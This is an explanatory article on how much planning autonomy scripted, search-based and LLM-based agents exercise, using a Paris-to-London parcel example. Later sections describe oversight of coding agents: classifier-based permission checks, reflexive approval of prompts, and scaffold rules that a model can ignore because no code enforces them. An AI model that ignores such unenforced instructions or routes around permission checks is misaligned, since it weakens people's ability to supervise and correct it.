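# How much autonomy LLM-based agents exercise in multistep planning, compared with scripted and search-based agents

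## What an agent is and what planning asks of it

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment based on what it has observed there. The environment can be a warehouse, a chessboard or the files on a computer. Many agents now in use run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people often call them autonomous or say that they make their own plans. Machine planning is much older than LLMs. Scripted agents follow rules that a designer wrote in advance, and search-based agents work out a course of action from a model of the world. Comparing the three kinds of agent requires knowing what decisions a task with many steps involves, because the designer, the user or the agent itself has to make each one.

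### Agents and language models

This definition is broad enough to include simple machines. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, Roli counts humans, robots and thermostats as agents, and writes each as a function f : P* → A, where P* is the set of possible histories of what the agent has perceived and A is the set of actions open to it. The slides give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. A short table can describe its behaviour. It sucks when its square is dirty, moves right when square A is clean, and moves left when square B is clean.

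Companies that sell LLM-based agents use the word more narrowly, and their definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and compared two prominent ones. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A courier firm's routing program with no language model could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its products, uses a looser definition that counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The broad definition is safer for comparing different kinds of agent, because a definition that requires self-direction would decide in advance how much self-direction there is.

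A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It continues a text one token at a time, each about as long as a short word. On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software, called the scaffold, carries out some of that text as actions (a web search, a command, a booking) and returns the results to the model as new text. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this loop into three steps: gather context, take an action, observe the outcome.

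### States, actions, goals and plans

The remaining terms come from automated planning, where researchers studied these problems long before language models. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines them formally. A state describes how things stand at one moment. An action turns one state into another, and the function γ(s, a) gives the state that follows when the agent performs action a in state s. If a is impossible in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. A goal is a condition the agent is to bring about, represented as the set of all states in which that condition holds.

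A planning problem consists of a system of states and actions with its function γ, an initial state s₀, and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a goal state.

Suppose a parcel in Paris must reach London. A van can drive from Paris to Calais by the direct motorway or through Lille, cross to Dover on a ferry, and drive on to London. A state records where the parcel is, where the van is and which roads are open. The parcel can be in the van or at any of the five places, the van can be at any of the five, and each of the four stretches of road (Paris to Calais, Paris to Lille, Lille to Calais, Dover to London) is either open or shut. Even this small problem has 6 × 5 × 2⁴ = 480 states. The goal, "the parcel is in London", is true in 80 of them, because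 the van can be anywhere and any of the roads can be open or shut. One plan that reaches the goal is to load the parcel, drive to Calais, take the ferry, drive to London and unload.

If the motorway to Calais closes while the van is still loading, the action "drive straight to Calais" becomes impossible and the plan no longer works. Ghallab and colleagues give a simple procedure for running a plan, which observes the state before each step, checks that the next action is possible, and reports failure if it is not. Such a failure should never occur in the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, that actions have certain outcomes, and that the agent always knows the current state. A closed road breaks the first assumption, and also the third if the driver learns of it only at the barrier.

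Ghallab and colleagues write that plans in open settings "are expected to fail", and that an agent's designer should treat replanning as part of normal operation. They separate planning, which looks ahead through predicted states, from acting, which responds to the states the agent actually observes. An agent can finish the whole plan before it acts (offline planning) or choose its actions as it goes along (online planning). As a compromise, it can plan part of the way, act, observe the result, and plan again. This handles surprises better, but the agent may reach a state from which it can't get to the goal, just as a driver who plans only as far as the port may arrive on a night when no ferry sails.

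### Three agents meet a closed road

A scripted agent has a rule for parcels from Paris to London: load, take the motorway to Calais, board the ferry. If its designer foresaw a motorway closure, another rule sends the van through Lille. Otherwise, the van waits at the barrier, or the program reports an error and a person takes over. Lassiter and Bent relay the general point that purely reactive agents, built from condition-action rules alone, can act only in situations that somebody thought through completely beforehand.

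A search-based agent starts with a map of roads and sailings, with their times and prices. It compares possible routes and takes the best. When news of the closure arrives, it deletes the motorway from the map, searches again and picks the Lille route, though nobody wrote a rule for that case. It cannot choose air freight if the map has no airports. The news also has to reach the map in a form the program can use. Translating the real world into symbols accurately and in time is an old difficulty for agents that reason over them.

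An LLM-based agent receives the request as an ordinary sentence, along with tools such as a traffic service, a booking site and email. The model writes an action, reads the result, and then writes the next action. If it reads that the motorway is shut, it may look up a detour, request a price from a second carrier, or email the sender to check whether Friday would work. No one has to list these responses in advance, but the agent may propose a detour that doesn't exist.

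All three vans may well end up on the road to Lille, and an observer could not tell them apart. But one van's designer chose the detour years ago, a search program computed another's that morning, and a language model suggested the last. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent planned, and one also has to know who or what made each decision.

### The seven planning decisions

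Any task of many steps leaves seven things to settle. For the parcel they are:

1. **What the goal is.** The parcel must reach London, but by when, at what price, and does a depot in the suburbs count or only the addressee's door?
2. **Which subgoals lead there.** Reaching Calais and then Dover is one way to divide the journey. Reaching an airport is the start of another.
3. **Which actions are available.** The van can drive and board ferries. Hiring a second courier is an option only if someone has given the agent a way to pay.
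4. **What the actions are assumed to do.** The plan takes for granted that the drive to Calais ends in Calais, within a certain number of hours, and that the ferry sails on time.
5. **Which action comes next.** With the parcel loaded, the van can leave at once or wait for the traffic report.
6. **Whether to revise the plan.** The motorway has closed. It may reopen in an hour, or the whole route may need to change.
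7. **When to stop or ask.** Someone's signature may end the job. A doubled price may be a reason to consult the sender first.

The formal definition of a planning problem already contains three of these decisions. Whoever writes the problem specifies the goal, the actions and, through γ, the actions' effects, so even a program that solves it flawlessly does not make those decisions.

The effects a plan assumes can be wrong in ways that go unnoticed. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish descriptive models of an action, which define when it is possible and what effects it has, from operational models, which specify how to carry it out. In their example of taking a book from a shelf, planning requires knowing only that the book is within reach and a hand is free, while the placement of the fingers matters only when acting. For the van, the descriptive model is a single line ("if the road is open,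 driving puts the van in Calais"), while the operational model includes lanes, fuel and roadworks. Planners use descriptive models because searching through operational ones would take far too long, but the resulting plans leave out whatever the descriptive models omit.

Planning autonomy is the number of these seven decisions that an agent makes itself, rather than its designer or user. The measure is rough because choosing the goal and choosing between two roads count as one decision each, though the goal constrains nearly everything that follows. An agent that picks one of two permitted routes and an agent that may hire any haulier in Europe also count equally as deciding the next action, though the second has far more options. Decisions can also be shared, as when the sender says "by Friday" and leaves the agent to guess how much the deadline matters. Default settings determine some decisions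 without anyone noticing, such as a limit that ends every job after fifty steps. The count is therefore most useful alongside a record of who made each decision and what the options were.

### What "autonomy" runs together

In everyday talk about AI, people often use "autonomous" to cover three separate properties at once. Planning autonomy is how far an agent plans for itself. Freedom from supervision is how far it may act without a person approving or watching its steps. Capability is what it can complete successfully, whatever it is permitted to do.

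Most published definitions of autonomy are about supervision. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent autonomous if it acts without human intervention and semi-autonomous if it has a human in the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Anthropic's informal definition is broader. It refers to independence from human "direction and oversight", which are separate because a person can stop directing an agent and still oversee it.

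Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues complained of confusion about autonomy in 2013, well before LLM-based agents existed. Their paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, splits autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more on their own than they were allowed to, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them step by step. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts the distinction in treating autonomy as something that has several dimensions and comes in degrees.

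Self-sufficiency is close to capability, and self-directedness, as the rovers illustrate it, is largely freedom from supervision. Neither quality identifies who does the planning, and simple machines show why that should be considered separately. A thermostat runs for years with nobody watching, and Bradshaw and colleagues grant it an admirable degree of both qualities within its narrow job. But it doesn't plan. It compares two temperatures and switches the heating on or off to reach a target that a person has set. A chess program is a harder case because it does look ahead, and it finds moves that no grandmaster would have found. It also plays without anyone's approval. But its goal is always checkmate, and the rules of the game fix both the available moves and their effects. The program is highly capable and completely unsupervised, yet it controls only a few of the seven decisions.

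An agent can also have planning autonomy without capability. An LLM-based courier might deliver a parcel to the wrong city even though it divided up the journey, chose every step and revised the plan twice without help.

The properties influence one another, which may be why people confuse them. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but must still seek approval first. They argue that organisations should assess what an agent can do and then decide separately what it may do. In their scheme, capability sets an upper limit on permission without determining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, partly because people cannot approve every action once the chains of actions grow long.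 Where organisations follow such advice, capability and freedom from supervision will tend to rise together, but they will remain distinct, and an agent's record of success will not show who chose its subgoals.

The separation is easy to see in coding agents, because their supervision is a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can plan an entire change to a program, including which files to read, what to rewrite and which tests to run. Under the default permissions described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, however, it had to ask before writing any file or running any command-line command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the default has since changed on several subscription plans. In auto mode, the user's checking is done by a classifier, a program that sorts commands into acceptable and potentially destructive ones. Manual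 mode is still available, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. The same model can write the same plan in either mode, so the new default gave the agent more freedom from supervision but no more of the seven decisions, except that it now has fewer occasions to stop and ask.

It is unclear how much supervision the old setting provided. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. Most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users were careless or checked each command and found nothing wrong.

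## What scripted and search-based agents decide for themselves

Designers of scripted agents usually organise their rules using a notation. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) compares several that people use to instruct robots. Finite-state machines and behaviour trees simply execute what the designer wrote. Hierarchical task networks involve some search, so they lie on the border between scripted and search-based agents.

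### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine consists of states, events, and transitions that specify which event moves the machine from one state to another. A "state" is a mode, such as "loading", and not a full description of the world. The van's machine might have six states: loading, driving to Calais, on the ferry, driving to London, unloading, and finished. For example, the event "parcel aboard" moves the machine from "loading" to "driving to Calais", and "arrived in Calais" then moves it to "on the ferry".

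To prepare for a closed road, the designer can add a seventh state, "driving through Lille", with a transition to it from "driving to Calais" for the event "motorway shut". But a transition works only while the machine is in the state it starts from. If only the driving state has a transition for the closure and the news arrives during loading, the news has no effect and the van still sets off for the motorway. As Filippone and colleagues note, the designer has to draw a separate transition from every state in which the event might matter.

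A finite-state machine that can switch from any of its n states to any other needs n(n − 1) transitions, so doubling the states from seven to fourteen raises the number of transitions from 42 to 182. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, compare transitions to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which jumps to another part of the code and never returns. Removing a state requires revising every transition that led to it. However, finite-state machines are easy to understand, and most teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American competition for driverless vehicles, used them.

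### Behaviour trees

Video game programmers developed behaviour trees as a more modular way to control characters. According to *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), the Halo games and the navigation software of ROS, the main open-source robotics platform, use them.

The program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root of the tree. Each node that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running. The leaves of the tree perform actions or check conditions, and the nodes above them route the ticks. Two types of routing node do most of the work:

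- A **sequence** node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A **fallback** node also ticks its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. It fails only if all of them fail.

The part of the van's tree that gets it to Calais could be a fallback node with three children:

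1. Check that the van is in Calais.
2. Sequence: check that the motorway is open, then drive along it.
3. Sequence: check that the roads through Lille are open, then drive that way.

Before the closure, the first child fails at every tick because the van isn't in Calais yet, and the tick moves on to the second child, where the driving action returns Running. Once the motorway shuts, the check in the second child returns Failure, the next tick reaches the third child, and the van takes the Lille road. The designer didn't have to draw a transition for the closure from every state, because the tree rechecks its conditions at each tick. If the roads through Lille are also shut, the fallback node fails and the van stops, unless the designer put another option higher up in the tree.

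Behaviour trees save the designer work, but they don't give the agent any more decisions than a finite-state machine does. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that each can describe anything the other can. A robot controlled by a behaviour tree can still seem to reconsider what it is doing. In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball out of its hand and puts it on the floor. The robot abandons the trip and goes back for the ball.

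With either notation, the designer makes all seven planning decisions. They define what counts as delivered, divide up the journey, list the actions, assume their effects, and decide the order, the detours and when to give up. The running program only detects which of the cases the designer foresaw has occurred.

### Hierarchical task networks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) leaves more for the agent to decide. The designer distinguishes primitive tasks, which the agent can carry out directly, from compound tasks, which it can't. For each compound task, the designer writes one or more methods, which are permitted ways of breaking the task into subtasks, often with conditions on when they apply. The planner starts from a compound task such as "deliver the parcel" and keeps replacing each compound task with the subtasks from one of its methods until only primitive tasks remain.

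*HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a common HTN notation, gives an example that fits the parcel almost unchanged. The task "deliver" has one method, which is to get to the package, pick it up, get to the destination and drop it. The task "get to" has three methods. The vehicle can do nothing if it is already there, drive there directly, or get to an intermediate place first and drive on from there.

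When the motorway is shut, the planner cannot use the direct drive for "get to Calais". It can use the method that goes through an intermediate place, and it finds Lille on the map, although no method mentions Lille. If the designer had instead written one method for the motorway and one for Lille, the planner would only have chosen between two prepared routes. An HTN can therefore be nearly a script or nearly a free search, depending on how general its methods are.

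Even general methods exclude some plans that would work. In standard HTN planning, a plan counts as a solution only if the planner can derive it from the initial task by applying methods. Suppose the designer describes an action for sending parcels by rail but forgets to include it in any method. If every road is shut, the planner will report failure even though a train could take the parcel. Höller and colleagues mention a variant that lets the planner insert actions from outside the hierarchy.

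HTNs also have no dedicated way to represent events or errors. If the road closes after the van has left, other software has to detect the closure and start the planner again, according to Filippone and colleagues.

Researchers have argued over how much help a planner should get from its designer. Georgievski and Aiello (2014) report in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, an HTN planner, because its badly written domain knowledge led it to plans that did not solve the problems. A dispute followed over whether giving a planner domain knowledge was cheating.

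Höller and colleagues distinguish the "physics" of a domain from "advice" to the planner. The fact that a road joins Paris to Lille is physics, while "try the motorway before Lille" is advice and contains part of the solution. Rich domain knowledge makes HTN planners fast on large, realistic problems, but *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that people need a lot of time to write it down.

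In an HTN agent, the designer still chooses the actions and their assumed effects, and the designer or user sets the initial task. The planner shares the choice of subgoals and the next action with the designer, because it chooses among the decompositions that the methods allow.

### Stating a problem for a search program

A purely search-based agent is given the rules of its problem but no guidance on how to solve it. The problem consists of the parts introduced earlier, namely states, actions, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. Even the parcel problem has 480 states, so planners read a compact description rather than a full list, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file defines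 the types of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

In PDDL, the van's "drive" action could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)))
```

Words with question marks are variables, so these four lines cover every vehicle and every stretch of road. The preconditions require the vehicle to be at the starting place and the road to be open. The effects delete the fact that the vehicle is at the starting place and add the fact that it is at the destination.

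A state is then the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that a deletes and adds. Driving from Paris to Calais removes "the van is at Paris" and adds "the van is at Calais". The fact "the parcel is in the van" stays as it was. When the motorway closes, "the road from Paris to Calais is open" drops out of the state and the action becomes impossible.

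In this description, driving takes no time, uses no fuel and never fails.

### Searching forward with a heuristic

A forward search starts from the initial state, finds the states that the possible actions lead to, and repeats this from the most promising one until it reaches a goal state. It judges how promising a state s is using a heuristic h(s), a quick estimate of how many actions separate s from the goal.

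The estimate can come from the problem description. *Marvin* (2011), a paper on a planner of that name, explains the most widely used technique, which is to solve a simplified version of the problem where actions never delete facts. In this version, a van that drives from Paris to Lille ends up in both cities. The simplified problem is much easier to solve, and the number of actions in its solution serves as h. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) presents a planner built on this idea, which outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 planning competition.

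Suppose the van and the parcel are both in Paris, the motorway is shut, all other roads are open in both directions, and the ferry is running. A search that always takes the option with the lowest estimate proceeds as follows.

| Situation | Estimate for each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Van and parcel in Paris | load 5, drive to Lille 6 | load |
| Paris, parcel aboard | drive to Lille 4, unload 6 | drive to Lille |
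| Lille, parcel aboard | drive to Calais 3, return to Paris 5, unload 5 | drive to Calais |
| Calais, parcel aboard | ferry to Dover 2, return to Lille 4, unload 4 | ferry to Dover |
| Dover, parcel aboard | drive to London 1, ferry back 3, unload 3 | drive to London |
| London, parcel aboard | unload 0, return to Dover 2 | unload |

The search found a valid plan of six actions. With the roads fixed, the problem has 6 × 5 = 30 states, and the search examined 11 of them. In larger problems the proportion is usually far smaller, and they can't be solved without a good heuristic.

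One of these estimates is too low. If the van drives to Lille without the parcel, seven more actions are needed: back to Paris, load, Lille, Calais, ferry, London, unload. The heuristic gives six, because in the simplified world the van still counts as being in Lille after it drives back to Paris, so it doesn't have to return there. The error does no harm here, since loading first still looks better, but in other problems a misleading estimate can send the search a long way in the wrong direction.

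The program computed its estimates from the descriptions of the actions and the map, and nobody advised it to go through Lille. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a program that computes a different heuristic by breaking the planning task into a hierarchy of smaller parts. That heuristic doesn't have to be written by hand for each domain either.

A search-based courier therefore chooses its own next action and, in effect, its own subgoals, since the search produces the stops along the route. It can also produce a new plan when the facts change, but the designer still controls when this happens, because someone has to write the software that updates the facts and restarts the search. The problem description supplies the goal, the actions and their assumed effects. It also determines when the agent stops, which is when the stated goal is true.

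### What a planner can guarantee

Computer scientists look for three properties in a planner: soundness (it returns only valid plans), completeness (it finds a plan whenever one exists), and optimality (it finds the best plan by a given measure, such as the fewest steps). Language models guarantee none of these, even though Corrêa and colleagues found that the best model solved slightly more benchmark tasks than the best conventional planner.

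A planner is sound if it applies γ correctly, and other software can check its plans. Corrêa and colleagues use VAL, which checks a plan against the PDDL description of the problem.

A search is complete if it always finds a plan when one exists, and skipping some actions can break that guarantee. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes how the planner FF saves time by committing to each improvement in its estimate of the distance to the goal and considering only actions that look helpful. This can lead to a dead end even on a solvable task, in which case FF starts again with a slower, complete search. Even a complete search needs enough time and memory to find a plan. With 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, the strongest conventional planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested left 126 of 360 tasks unsolved.

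To find an optimal plan, a planner has to consider both the cost of the actions so far and the estimated cost of those to come. The best-known algorithm that does this, A*, ranks states by the sum of the two. It finds a lowest-cost plan provided that its estimates never exceed the true remaining cost. But a person defines the cost. If every action has a cost of 1, the planner will choose one slow road over two fast ones. To minimize travel time instead, the designer has to include it in the model.

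All three guarantees apply only to the planner's model of the world, which may be outdated or incomplete. If the map contains a ferry that stopped running last year, a sound planner may put the van on it. If the map has no airports, a complete planner can prove that no plan exists even when a cargo plane to London has room at the nearest airport.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Board games defeat a simple forward search because the opponent also moves and the number of positions is enormous, about 10⁴⁷ in chess according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by sampling. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, and repeats four steps hundreds or thousands of times:

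1. **Selection.** Starting at the current position, follow the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add the next position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate how good the new position is. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.
4. **Backup.** Go back along the path, adding the result to the average of every move on it and increasing each move's visit count by one.

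A common rule for the score in the selection step is

mean value + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that the designer sets. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried.

Suppose N = 100 and c = 1.4. Move A has 70 visits and a mean value of 0.6, while move B has 30 visits and a mean of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + 1.4·√(4.605/70) ≈ 0.96, and B scores 0.5 + 1.4·√(4.605/30) ≈ 1.05. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher mean, because B's value is less certain after only 30 visits. If B then lost four times in a row, its score would fall just below A's and the search would return to A. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits, which would be A.

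With unlimited simulations, the method converges on the best move. In practice it has to stop long before that, so its play depends heavily on how well it evaluates positions.

### AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions

For decades, people wrote the rules that chess programs used to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program of the time, scored positions by adding up weighted features such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Stockfish also had a carefully tuned book of openings and many special rules about which moves to examine more deeply. In Go, according to *Learning to Play*, nobody managed to write heuristics that worked, so programs had to learn them.

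AlphaZero, built by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, replaced this handwritten knowledge with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network began with random settings and improved as AlphaZero played against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the actual result more accurately and to match the moves that the tree search had preferred. The search used the network's estimates instead of random games, and concentrated on moves the network gave a high probability.

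AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and didn't lose any of their 100 games. The same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), though Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

AlphaZero's designers also list the knowledge they supplied. The program received the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The designers chose how to encode the board and the moves, including a fixed list of 4,672 possible chess moves, and they stopped very long games and scored them as draws. They also had AlphaZero resign in the matches if its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

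Learning to evaluate positions made AlphaZero much more capable, but it had no more planning decisions to make than a search program with handwritten evaluations. Both choose the next move and search again after the opponent replies. The rules of the game define the goal, the available actions and their effects.

### MuZero learns what its actions do

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, took over one of these decisions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game had ended. In MuZero's search, a learned model does all three.

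The model has three parts. The first turns what the program has observed, such as the board or the last few screens of a video game, into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third estimates the final outcome and the best moves. The parts are trained only to predict rewards, outcomes and moves accurately, so the internal state doesn't have to resemble a real board.

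MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator to search with, and beat the previous best system in 42 of them.

A learned model can be wrong, however, which can limit how much an agent gains from looking further ahead. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times longer than in training. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there.

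MuZero thus decided what to assume about the effects of its actions, as well as what to do next. It did not choose its goal, which was to win the board games and score highly in the Atari games, or the set of actions available to it. The game's environment still supplied the legal moves at the start of each search, and the Atari games allowed at most 18 joystick actions.

A search program works only on a problem that someone else has stated, but it can produce plans that nobody foresaw. No designer chose the search-based van's route through Lille, for example. Similarly, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero, by playing against itself, had discovered all twelve of the openings that people play most often in an online chess database.

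## What designers give an LLM-based agent

Most LLM-based agents plan in text written by a language model, which their scaffold calls in a short loop. Unlike search-based agents, they have no code that compares sequences of actions. Designers still heavily influence the plan, because they write much of what the model reads and decide what the scaffold does with the model's output.

### The agent loop

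The text that a model receives each time it runs is called its context. It contains the designer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and a record of what has happened so far. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
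        show output to the user and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        if the permissions allow it:
            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "call refused"
        add result to context
    if no turns or money remain:
        stop
```

A tool call is a piece of output in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Suppose a courier agent has tools for checking roads, looking up ferries and dispatching a van, and a user asks it to get a parcel from Paris to London by Friday. The run might go as follows:

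1. The model writes that the motorway to Calais is the quickest route but may be closed, and calls the road tool. The scaffold queries the traffic service and adds the answer to the context: the motorway is shut until Saturday.
2. The model reads the whole context again, now with the closure at the end. It writes that the van could go through Lille, and makes three calls at once, to check both roads and the evening ferries. The roads are open and a ferry leaves at 20:15.
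3. The model calls the dispatch tool with the route through Lille. The scaffold books the van and adds the confirmation.
4. The model writes a message giving the user the route and the arrival time. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The model chose to check the motorway, and it could have sent the van straight there instead.

A model stores nothing between calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the conversation with every request. The scaffold therefore controls what information the model has about its earlier work.

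Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all for programming, and found a variation of this loop in each. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. The loop also suits slower work. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, may wait two days for a manager to approve the price, and tracks the order for weeks until the goods arrive.

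### Where the loop came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating between reasoning and acting. Language models had controlled agents before, and Yao and colleagues credit an earlier robotics system, Inner Monologue, with feeding results from the environment back to the model. Their addition was to let the model write down its reasoning between actions.

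In their notation, an agent at step t chooses an action from a set A on the basis of its context cₜ, which contains all its observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A piece of text from L, called a thought, has no effect on the environment. It only becomes part of the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought).

If the model writes "first find the lamp, then take it to the desk", it can read that plan again at every later step.

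Yao and colleagues tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-based game, with a language model that had no special training for them. The agent completed 71% of the tasks with the best of six prompts. Without thoughts, its best result was 45%, and it often failed to divide up the goal or lost track of what it had already done. An earlier agent that had learned from 100,000 expert runs for each type of task completed 37%.

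But the model had help with its planning, because the prompts contained example runs in which people had written out how to divide the goal, track the subgoals and choose the next one. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to how closely the examples resembled the tasks, rather than to the alternation of reasoning and acting. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could affect performance. If that is right, the designers of the early ReAct agents supplied more of the plan than one would assume from the agents' loop of reasoning and acting.

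### What the scaffold supplies

Designers of current agents supply much more than example runs. Each item in the table settles or narrows at least one of the seven planning decisions.

| What designers supply | Planning decisions it affects |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The limits of the goal, the rough subgoals, when to ask |
| Tools and their descriptions | The available actions and their assumed effects |
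| Permissions | The available actions, when to ask |
| Memory files | Potentially all seven, through standing instructions and facts |
| To-do list | The subgoals, which the model writes down and updates |
| Summaries of old context | The goal and any revision of the plan, through what the model still knows |
| Subagents | The subgoals, through the kinds of help on offer |
| Token or money budget | When to stop |
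| Stopping rules | When to stop or ask |

The system prompt is the set of instructions the designer puts at the start of the context. OpenAI's recommended prompt for its GPT-5.3-Codex model tells the agent to "proactively gather context, plan, implement, test, and refine". These are rough subgoals for any programming task, but the model still has to work out what to implement and test. The prompt also tells the model to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing, so the agent decides part of the goal itself. Other instructions limit the agent's autonomy. Barbaste and colleagues found that six scaffolds warn the model against doing more than the user asked.

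But a model can ignore an instruction. In OpenCode, another coding agent, the description of the editing tool warns that an edit will fail unless the agent has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that enforces this and found none. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, does enforce the restrictions of its planning mode. The scaffold lets the model write only to the plan file until the plan has been reviewed.

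Tool descriptions do part of what PDDL does for a search program, but much less precisely. The PDDL description of "drive" lists every precondition and effect. Bolin shows that the description of Codex's main tool begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output" and then lists the tool's inputs. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, so the designer gives the agent an enormous choice of actions and leaves the model to predict most of their effects. The number of tools is a poor guide to an agent's options, because a shell can do most of what a computer can do. Mini-SWE-Agent has only a shell, while the March 2026 version of Claude Code that Barbaste and colleagues examined had 43 tools.

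Designers can also prevent mistakes by changing a tool. In Anthropic's December 2024 essay *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang recall that their coding agent kept getting file locations wrong after it moved to a different folder. The errors stopped when they changed the tool to accept only complete file paths.

When permissions block an action, the agent may have to decide what to do instead. According to Anthropic's documentation of the loop in Claude Code, the model receives a refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't continue. If the user refuses to pay for air freight, for example, the courier agent has to decide whether to look for a train or give up.

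Memory files carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two kinds: a file called CLAUDE.md, where users write lasting instructions, and another where the agent saves its own notes. Up to 200 lines of those notes load at the start of each session, so an agent's choice may depend on something it noted weeks earlier.

When the context of a session nears the most text the model can handle, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold includes in every request. If the summary omits the words "by Friday", the courier agent's goal will change slightly without anyone having decided to change it.

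Some scaffolds also have a to-do list tool, in which the model records its steps, but designers have begun to treat it as optional. Codex's list became opt-in on 31 August 2026, according to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), and Claude Code supplies its list only on request with some models. A designer or user also writes a description of each subagent, which the model consults when deciding whether to delegate, according to Anthropic.

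### Who decides when to stop

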